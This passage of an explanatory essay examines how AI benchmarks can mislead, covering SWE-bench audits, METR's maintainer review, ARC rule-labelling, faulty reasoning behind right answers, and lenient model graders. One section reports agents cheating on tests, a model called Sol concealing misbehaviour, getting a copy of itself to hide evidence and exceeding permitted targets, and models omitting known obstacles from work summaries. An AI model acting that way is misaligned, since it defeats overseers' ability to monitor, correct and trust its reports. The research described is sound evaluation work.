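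OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best models' scores on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too. This time, an automated system flagged likely flaws in the problems by examining the models' attempts and failure records, which can also reveal when an agent cheats.

### What project maintainers would merge

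A patch can also pass sound tests without cheating and still be of no use to the project. Open-source maintainers review each patch and decide whether to merge it into the official code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

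The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Scores based on their decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than scores based on the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

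The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50% using METR's estimate of the human rate, but could be anywhere from 42% to 62% given that range. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5 had considerably more code quality problems than Anthropic's models did.

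Tests miss such problems because they only run the code on a limited set of inputs. Suppose someone reports that a function crashes when it receives an empty list, and the new test checks that it returns zero instead. A patch that makes the function return zero whenever anything goes wrong will pass, but it will also hide every other error from the function's users. Poor style doesn't affect test results. If a patch copies 50 lines instead of calling an existing function, the program works, but the next developer to fix a mistake in those lines has to know there are two copies.

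METR does not claim that agents cannot write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after review. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the test scores, but this finding depended on which models it included.

The study also assumes that maintainers would reject any patch that fails the tests, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. METR checked failed patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one. The two results are compatible, because a test that could reject a correct patch may still have correctly rejected the patches in METR's sample. But with only 27 issues checked, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

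METR's November update takes a different approach to the few tasks it includes that automatic tests can't judge. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Faisal adds that the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest a much larger gap. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares data on how OpenAI and Google use agents with extrapolations from METR's chart. According to Faisal's summary, agents can handle real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate, while the extrapolations are 33 and 41 times higher. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment by Naam. Real tasks also depend on knowledge of a company's code and earlier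 conversations, which METR deliberately keeps out of its tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from automatic scoring.

### The limits of reading logs

A log shows what an agent did, but not always why. An agent might open a file that contains the answer while looking through a folder, and solve the task without using it. Deleting the file and rerunning the agent several times would show whether its success depended on the file. This is the same test as removing the copyright tag from the horse photographs.

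If an agent remembers the answer from training, the log may show nothing unusual, because the agent writes a correct patch. In the `edit_only` case, the evidence came from the model's written reasoning, which doesn't always match what determined the output.

Reading is also slow. At half an hour per run, one person would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, to read 1,000 runs. METR therefore uses language models and keyword searches to narrow down the runs. A keyword search finds only tricks that somebody has already thought of, and a language model can miss a new one. Human reviewers can correct false alarms, but they can't catch cheating in a run that nobody flagged. Reading a random sample of unflagged runs would give a rough estimate of how much cheating was missed. If 100 such runs contained no cheating, the rate among the rest would probably be below 3%.

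An agent may also hide what it is doing. METR reports that Sol concealed misbehaviour and, in incidents at OpenAI, tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, but warned that a later model that shows much less misbehaviour may have learned to evade detection.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and Sol difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they were permitted to work on. Sol did so in 48% of cases when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, OpenAI flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Astra may well behave better, but OpenAI acknowledges that models can recognise when they are being evaluated, which limits what these tests can show.

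An agent's summary of its work can't replace the log. OpenAI's system card for two later models reports that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

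## Abstract puzzles solved with unintended rules

A coding agent leaves a log of its commands, but a language model that solves a puzzle may return only the answer. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, called demonstrations, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) points out that such benchmarks supply the correct grids but not the rules, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned the intended logic.

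Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, therefore asked three models for the rule as well as the grid, and compared the models' rules with rules written by people. They used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that are easier than ARC's and cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 tasks. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which introduced the set, suggests that ARC might be too hard to be fully useful for research.

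### A puzzle that two rules solve

One ConceptARC puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of the input. Models usually receive the grids as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour. In this invented version, every grid is a single row:

| | Input | Right answer | Answer by Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 4 4 7 2 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Demonstration 2 | 1 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Test | 3 6 9 | 6 | 6 |
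| Another test | 6 3 9 | 3 | 6 |

A person in the study wrote that the answer is the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead gave a rule that finds the numbers that appear least often, sorts them, and returns the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. In demonstration 1, only 7 appears once, so the rule returns 7. In the first test, all three numbers appear once, so it returns 6, the second smallest. Claude's rule also fit the demonstrations in the real puzzle and produced the right grid. The last row shows how the rule can fail.

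Beger and colleagues read each rule and gave it one of three labels, using the designers' own rules as a reference. A correct-intended rule fits the demonstrations and uses the concept the puzzle is about. A correct-unintended rule, such as Claude's, fits the demonstrations in some other way. An incorrect rule doesn't fit them.

These labels don't depend on whether the final grid was right. In another puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the objects by size, then by colour number, and removed the first two. This rule fit every demonstration, so it was labelled correct-unintended, even though it gave the wrong grid on the test.

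Adding test grids doesn't always expose an unintended rule. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule tends to work because the other shapes hide part of the bottom one, and it would have worked on all three of the puzzle's test grids. It could fail if the shape on top were a thin ring.

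### Accuracy and rules in text and in images

The models could do a medium amount of reasoning before they answered. In some runs, they could also write and run Python code. The people saw the puzzles as images. The table includes only first attempts.

| | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
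| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

By these scores, o3 was slightly better than people in text and far worse in images. Beger and colleagues' scoring penalised answers in the wrong format. Accepting those answers would have raised Claude's score from 60.2% to 72.5% and left o3's and Gemini's text scores unchanged.

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the general ability that the test should measure. A tired pupil may know how to divide and still get an answer wrong. Conversely, the horse Clever Hans tapped the right numbers but couldn't count. In this study, grid accuracy measures performance, and the stated rules are evidence of competence.

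The next table gives the labels for the runs with Python, separately for right and wrong grids. The percentages don't add up to 100 in groups where a rule was missing or unclear.

| | Right grid: intended | Right grid: unintended | Right grid: incorrect | Wrong grid: intended | Wrong grid: unintended | Wrong grid: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 9.4% | 52.1% | 35.9% |
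| Gemini, text | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 25.3% | 65.3% |
| Claude, text | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 29.6% | 20.8% | 36.1% |
| o3, images | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 27.6% | 18.2% | 45.9% |
| Gemini, images | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 20.1% | 5.8% | 71.2% |
| Claude, images | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 11.2% | 2.7% | 71.4% |
| People, images | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | – | – | – |

When o3 or Gemini got a grid right in text, its rule was unintended or incorrect about 27% of the time. The figure was about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. But 18.8% of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to label. Excluding those rules raises the figure for people to 9%. Counting them all as unintended or incorrect would raise it to 26%, almost the same as o3's. It is unlikely that all of them were, but the size of the gap between people and the models is uncertain.

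Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overstate the models' competence in text and understate it in images. One way to check this is to add up all the intended rules, whether the grid was right or wrong. They did this for images, and the same calculation works for text:

| | Text: right grids | Text: intended rules | Images: right grids | Images: intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
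| Gemini | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the puzzles were presented as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Many of the failures were visual errors, such as misjudging the size of the grid. The raters saw signs of such errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's.

When the tasks were presented as text, accuracy was well above how often the model stated the intended rule for two of the three models, o3 and Gemini, but not for Claude. o3's accuracy was 20 percentage points higher than Claude's, but the two stated the intended rule equally often, so ranking the models by accuracy would hide this tie.

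### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

More than one rule usually fits two or three demonstrations, and a solver who finds any of them has arguably done the task as set. Beger and colleagues partly agree, describing unintended rules as a mismatch with the abstractions the puzzles should test rather than as errors. ARC relies on solvers to prefer simple rules about objects, numbers and shapes, and a solver without that preference can find a rule that fits every demonstration and still produce the wrong grid.

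In the published results for text inputs, o3 produced the right grid for about 96% of the tasks where it stated the intended rule, but only 55% where it stated an unintended one. The figures were 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. Some of this difference is expected because the answer key follows the intended rule, and unintended rules may also be more common on hard puzzles. Even so, anyone who wants a model to solve more puzzles of the same kind has good reason to care which rule it used.

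The label also covers rules of very different quality. A rule that sorts colours by their numbers depends on an arbitrary code, so it fails if someone numbers the colours differently. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini checked whether a cell touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. A programmer might well define "outside" this way. The rule could fail on thick shapes because it covers only direct neighbours, but it is much closer to the concept than sorting colour numbers is.

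People also adopt wrong rules. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people, and those who failed a puzzle often submitted the same wrong grid as others who failed it.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried to reconstruct the rules behind wrong answers without asking anyone to state them. They used a language model to make small changes to a program that solves the puzzle, and kept a changed program only if it produced exactly the same grid as the wrong answer. This worked for 49% of people's wrong answers, excluding those that looked like slips. In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the least common shape red. Some people apparently coloured the rightmost shape instead, which fits the first two demonstrations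 but not the third.

Such partial rules made up 20.9% of the reconstructed human attempts, and only 1.7% were rules that fit every demonstration. For Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%, but on a smaller set of puzzles. By contrast, for 52% of its wrong grids in text, o3 stated an unintended rule that fit every demonstration. The studies used different puzzles and methods, so the comparison is rough. LeGris and colleagues also search only near the correct program, so they would probably miss a rule as unusual as Claude's.

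### How far to trust the labels

Deciding what counts as intended takes judgement. To measure how much the raters differed, four of them labelled the same 192 rules independently. On average, two raters agreed on 84.8% of the rules. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so Beger and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Their average kappa was 0.70, which implies a chance agreement of about 49%. This kappa is high enough to compare groups of rules, but many individual labels are debatable.

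The human data are less complete, because the researchers who collected them asked for rules only when the grid was right, so nobody knows how many people had the right idea but made a mistake in drawing it. People are recorded as stating the intended rule in 54% of all their attempts (74.0% of 73.0%), slightly below o3's 57.3% in text. The study therefore shows that people who solve a puzzle are more likely than o3 to state the intended rule, but not that people find that rule more often overall.

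The people also saw images, so they had no colour numbers to sort. Beger and colleagues concede that people might take the same shortcuts if they worked from text, which nobody has tested. They reply that other researchers had inferred humanlike abstraction from scores on this same text format, and that the new results count against that inference. This seems fair, but the comparison still mixes differences between people and models with differences between images and text.

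A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the grid. In text, the rule matched the grid in 92% to 98% of the cases examined, depending on the model, and in images it matched in 94% to 97%. The stated rules are therefore usually related to the answers. But a model writes the rule and the grid in the same reply, so it could find the grid one way and then describe a different rule that fits. For example, both rules match the answer 6 in the invented test row 3 6 9.

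Changing the input gives more direct evidence. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and &, which leaves the puzzles the same, and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on each of two puzzle sets. On the original ARC, its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in the other. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to about 15%. Beger and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the digits and may have been using numerical shortcuts. But the model may just be worse at reading grids of unfamiliar symbols. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would distinguish the two explanations, because the digits would stay familiar but their order would lose its meaning.

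The labels also vary between runs. When each model attempted 48 of the tasks three times, only 54% to 56% of its rules received the same label every time, although the totals hardly changed. The labels therefore describe how a model tends to respond rather than a fixed strategy for each puzzle.

### What later studies add

Nobody seems to have repeated the rule labelling on the newer models that have overtaken these three. Two studies from 2026 approach the question in other ways.

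In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether five newer models could use a rule in several ways. After seeing the demonstrations, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. On 400 public ARC puzzles, the models produced the right grid 63% to 89% of the time, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

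Much of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass five tests instead of one. A model that passes each test 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time if the results were independent. In a smaller experiment with GPT-5.4, running five different tests once each revealed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when one test was run five times. Using different tests therefore reveals some additional failures, but fewer than the headline gap suggests. The change in ranking is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 24 percentage points more correct grids than Kimi K2.5, yet both passed all five tests on about 38% of the puzzles.

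In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids per puzzle. Their best-performing model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Some of these failures may be slips in copying a large grid, but a model that had found the right rule and could apply it reliably would solve all ten. Solving one grid is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the rule.

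They also trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it fully solved 2% of them, and with 24 it solved 58%. Apparently, too many rules fit three demonstrations for this network to find the intended one. The language models they tested averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles. The new puzzles may be harder, but the models may also have seen the originals in training, because those have been public since 2023.

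### Current ARC scores

The original ARC is now called ARC-AGI-1, and the best models solve nearly all of it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, matching the previous best results on both.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which compares the number of actions a model needs for each level with the number a person needed:

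$$\text{score} = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that takes 20 actions to complete a level scores 25% for that level if the second best of ten first-time human players took 10. All the models tested at the launch in March 2026 scored below 1%. Opus 5 later reached 30.2%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports GPT-6 Astra's scores with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the games). Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, so TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats 62.7% as the comparable score.

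The same model produced both of Astra's scores, so the lower one understates what it can do when it keeps its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. A harness can also contribute knowledge that the model lacks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness people had built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

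High scores on new games make it less likely that a model relies on a quirk of one puzzle, but they don't show which rules the model uses. The Decoder also describes tests of Opus 5 on a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The pattern would be consistent with training on similar games, though one private benchmark is limited evidence.

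ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules. Researchers could check those rules against the games' code, so they would not need human raters to judge whether the rules are correct.

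## Language models that give correct answers with faulty reasoning

A solution to a hard physics question can run to a dozen steps, and one of them can be false even if the final answer is right. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They chose 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions, many of which current models still get wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution to each question in numbered steps, for a total of 237 solutions. The researchers planted no errors, so the models made all the mistakes themselves.

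Of the 237 solutions, 83 ended in a wrong answer and 154 in a right one. Among the 154, 24 (16%) contained a false step. It would be easy to conclude that one right answer in six was a lucky guess, but most of the false steps had no bearing on the answer:

| What was wrong | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An error in an abandoned attempt, or one the model later corrected | 8 | A matrix that supposedly had rank 1, until a later step calculated the rank correctly |
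| A false side claim | 7 | A mistake about a wave's phase, when the question asked for its amplitude |
| A slip in algebra or numbers that did not affect the result | 7 | An unwanted factor that appeared twice and cancelled out |
| No valid argument for the answer | 2 | Described below |

One of the last two questions asked which property of a violin changes when a mute sits on the bridge, and whether it goes up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude of a resonance falls. The question was about the resonance's frequency, which also falls, because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of them were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right. With a limit of 11.82, the same argument would have given a wrong count.

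Only 2 of the 154 right answers, or 1.3%, lacked a valid argument. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 5%. It may be higher on tests that include multiple-choice questions, which Yeadon and colleagues left out and which are easier to guess.

### How firm is the count of 24?

Yeadon and colleagues marked the first step that contained a false claim about the problem, the physics, the mathematics or the solution's earlier reasoning. They counted a false claim as an error even if the model later corrected it, but they did not count abandoned approaches or missing justifications.

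Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 challenged its labels, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also produced its own labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing everything. The study's lead author then settled the disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label.

The physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was right for 95.6% of the solutions they had both labelled. They agreed on whether there was an error for 79.3%, which leaves about 36 disagreements, more than the 24 solutions in question. When both named a false step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. The lead author personally decided 16 of the 24 labels, and GPT-5.5 had written a third of the solutions it helped to label. A different team could easily have counted 15 or 35 solutions instead of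 24.

Of the 99 questions the team reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible. The team used corrected answers for the questions it kept.

### Graders who know the answer

Reading every step takes a lot of work, so developers would like models to do it. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models grade the solutions. The graders had to decide whether each solution contained an error and identify the first false step. In one condition, they received only the problem and the solution. In another, they also received the right answer and a warning that a solution can reach it through faulty reasoning.

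| Average over the eight graders | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, all solutions | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Balanced accuracy, solutions with right answers only | 0.586 | 0.597 |
| Share of faulty solutions where the grader named the right step | 0.261 | 0.379 |

Nearly all the improvement came from solutions with wrong answers, where detection rose by 29.9 percentage points. Detection fell by 8.3 points on the 24 faulty solutions with right answers, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0. There is therefore no evidence that knowing the answer helped on these 24 solutions, and no firm evidence that it hurt.

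A grader who knows the correct answer can compare it with the last line of the solution. A program that did only this would catch the 83 of 107 faulty solutions that have wrong answers, and it would raise no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.888, better than the graders' average, but it would miss all 24 faulty solutions that have correct answers.

Graders have good reason to be less suspicious of a solution when its final answer matches the correct one, because only 16% of solutions with the right answer contained an error, compared with 45% of all solutions. But because right answers usually come with sound reasoning, the graders' overall score is weak evidence of how well they check reasoning.

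To test this explanation, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the graders the same solutions and changed only the answer presented as correct. The graders flagged a faulty solution 65.9 percentage points less often when its own wrong answer was presented as correct than when they saw the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they saw no answer. In 177 cases, a grader had found the exact false step unaided. The grader passed the solution in 98 of these cases when the wrong answer was presented as correct, compared with 2 when it saw the true answer.

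In the reverse test, 50 sound solutions appeared beside a wrong answer marked as correct. Flags rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new ones blamed a step in the middle of the solution instead of its conclusion. The graders were reporting errors in reasoning that was sound according to the human and model labels.

Stronger graders were no safer from false confirmation. Anthropic's Fable 5 performed best of the eight graders when they weren't given the answer, but false confirmation cut its detection of these faulty solutions from 83% to 19%. About one in six of the reviewed questions had a faulty reference answer, so graders could receive false confirmation unintentionally.

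### Does the written reasoning match the computation?

A solution can be sound in every step and still not describe how the model got its answer. For example, a model that had memorized the answer in training could write a valid derivation of it. The same question of faithfulness arose for heatmaps and for the rules that models stated for puzzles.

In an early demonstration, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons for the choice and did not mention the pattern. The position of the answer was a spurious cue, like the copyright tag on the horse pictures, and reading the explanations would not have revealed that the models used it.

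Anthropic reported a simpler case in 2025, after tracing the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is valid but is not the method it had used.

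The model gave this description after the answer. If it had written out the carrying first, it might have used those steps to get the result. So a reasoning trace could be more faithful than an explanation given afterwards, and one can test this by changing the trace.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEVAL*, did so on 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. They first let a model solve a problem normally. Then they ran it again with a flawed argument for a wrong answer already placed at the start of its reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let it continue. OpenAI's o3 had written these arguments. They used only cases in which the planted argument contradicted the model's own conclusion, and they scored each pair of runs as

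$$RF = \chi(o)\cdot\chi(o')\cdot\kappa(o,o')$$

Here $o$ is the normal output and $o'$ is the output after the planted argument. $\chi$ is 1 if the reasoning, any explanation and the answer all support the same conclusion, or if the text identifies a reason for changing it. $\kappa$ is 1 if the planted argument changed the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer. Each is 0 otherwise, so the model counts as faithful only if all three terms are 1.

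In an invented example, a model normally argues for option B and chooses it, and the planted argument supports C:

| What the model writes next | Its answer | Consistent? | Changed? | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for C | C | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Argues for C | B, without a reason | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
| Argues for B and ignores the planted argument | B | No | No | Unfaithful |
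| Points out the planted mistake, then argues for B | B | Yes | No | Unfaithful |

The last row looks like a defect in the measure, because a model that correctly points out the mistake still fails under the published formula. This defect probably doesn't explain most of the failures, since Han and colleagues found that the main cause was inconsistency after the planted argument.

Across 12 openly available models, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. The share of faithful results was lowest on code (24%) and mathematics (28%), compared with 70% on legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to correct an error in a calculation to finish it, and often does so without mentioning it, whereas it can argue either side of a legal question.

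They also compared accuracy with faithfulness, treating each model's results on one task as one data point. After they removed the overall differences between models and between tasks, the correlation was 0.09, with an uncertainty range of −0.14 to 0.31. Accuracy was a poor guide to faithfulness, although the data don't rule out a modest link. The correlation also doesn't apply to individual answers. It is weak partly because of the design, since a model that follows the planted argument counts as faithful but gets the answer wrong.

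Reinforcement learning may contribute to the problem. Han and colleagues compared versions of two small models before and after this training, which now mostly rewards a correct final answer in the right format. Faithfulness fell from 60% to 46% in one model and from 61% to 51% in the other. Two models are limited evidence, but the drops are what we would expect if training never rewards the reasoning itself.

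RFEVAL compares pieces of text, so it can't detect a case like the addition example, in which the description and the answer agree. An answer can also follow from reasoning that is wrong. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) added an irrelevant passage to 60 economics problems and gave them to 38 models. When he asked for an explanation, the share of responses with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%. The share whose answer followed from the reasoning hardly changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%, so a reader who checked only that would have largely missed the decline. A model did the grading, so the exact figures are uncertain.

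### Good explanations for wrong answers

An explanation can also make a wrong answer harder to catch. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about pictures, such as charts and medical scans. For each picture, question and answer, they varied only the accompanying explanation.

| Average over the 14 judges | No explanation | Plain justification | Step-by-step reasoning |
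|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% |

The explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, without clearly changing how well they told right from wrong. The judges accepted more wrong answers but also more right ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Overall accuracy alone therefore doesn't show the increase in accepted wrong answers.

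Persuasive arguments built with 41 rhetorical techniques misled the judges no more than a plain justification did. Empty text that looked like an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, and reasoning copied from another question made them much stricter. The judges were therefore responding to the content, not just to the extra length.

The effect varied widely among judges. The share of wrong answers rejected fell by about 20 points for the openly available judges and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial ones. It rose slightly for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Even without explanations, the judges missed more than half of the wrong answers. A judge that can't read a chart reliably has little basis for rejecting a confident description of it. But persuasive explanations also led judges to accept wrong answers to easy questions, so the difficulty of the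 pictures can't be the only cause.

### From final answers to proofs

Mathematics competitions offer another way to check the reasoning behind a model's answers, because some grade only a final number and others grade a full proof. In early 2025, the best models matched top human competitors in contests that grade only the number. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) then tested 11 models on the six proof problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), with experienced human judges grading each proof out of 7 points. The best model averaged 12.6 of 42 points, or 30%, and seven of the 11 scored below 5%.

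The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Some called a crucial step trivial, or checked a pattern for small numbers and asserted that it held for all numbers. Grading only the final number can miss these flaws. On one problem, the model QwQ worked out that all even numbers met the condition but gave its final answer as just 2, apparently because it had been trained to end with a single boxed result.

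The olympiad problems are harder than the numerical-answer ones and are graded differently, so these low scores don't show that the models had reached their earlier answers by invalid reasoning. A fair comparison would grade both the answer and the argument on the same problems, as the physics study did. In that study, which used much newer models, counting only right answers overstated the number of solutions with a valid argument by 2 out of 154.

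Proof scores have since risen sharply. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO. The 340 human competitors had a median score of 6 out of 42 and a top score of 35, according to *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026). *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that official graders gave 30 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal cutoff.

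A model with a strong proof score may still fail to recognise when it has no proof. MathArena's developers built one test by altering statements from recent research papers to make them false. They ask the model to prove each statement, and it passes only if it answers that the statement is false or that it can't prove it. No one has to check the proofs, because any proof of a false statement must contain an error.

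| Model | Proofs, USAMO 2026 | False statements it did not claim to prove |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs but claimed to prove most of the false research statements. The research statements are probably harder than the olympiad problems, and asking for a proof suggests that one exists. But a mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true would make the same kind of request, and would have to check every line of the reply.

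### Who grades the proofs?

Human experts are slow and costly, and the first attempts to replace them with models went badly. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme and a verified solution, and compared their totals with those of the human judges:

| Proofs written by | Human judges | o4-mini as grader | o3-mini as grader | Claude 3.7 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
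| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 | 17.1 |

Of the three graders, o4-mini came closest by far to the human scores, but it favoured proofs by OpenAI's models. The other two consistently gave too many points. The human judges ranked DeepSeek-R1 first of the 11 models, while o3-mini ranked QwQ first and gave it about 20 times as many points as the human judges had. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) helps to explain such errors. It compared a grader that had reference material with one that did not, and examined their 20 largest disagreements. In 80% of them, the proof was well presented but had a fundamental logical error. One such proof got 1 point from the grader with the material and 7 from the grader without it. *QEDBENCH* (2026) likewise finds that model judges are too lenient with university-level proofs and that they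 reward invented proofs of impossible theorems.

The reference solution seems to help here, whereas the reference answer did not help with the 24 physics solutions. A worked solution lets the grader compare the steps as well as the final answer.

More recent results conflict. *Beyond Benchmarks* found that a panel of three models gave proofs for the 2026 USAMO problems almost the same scores as people did. But the human reviewers checked the proofs after the panel had graded them, which may have moved their scores closer to the panel's. One of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66.1%, while the final human score was 47.0%.

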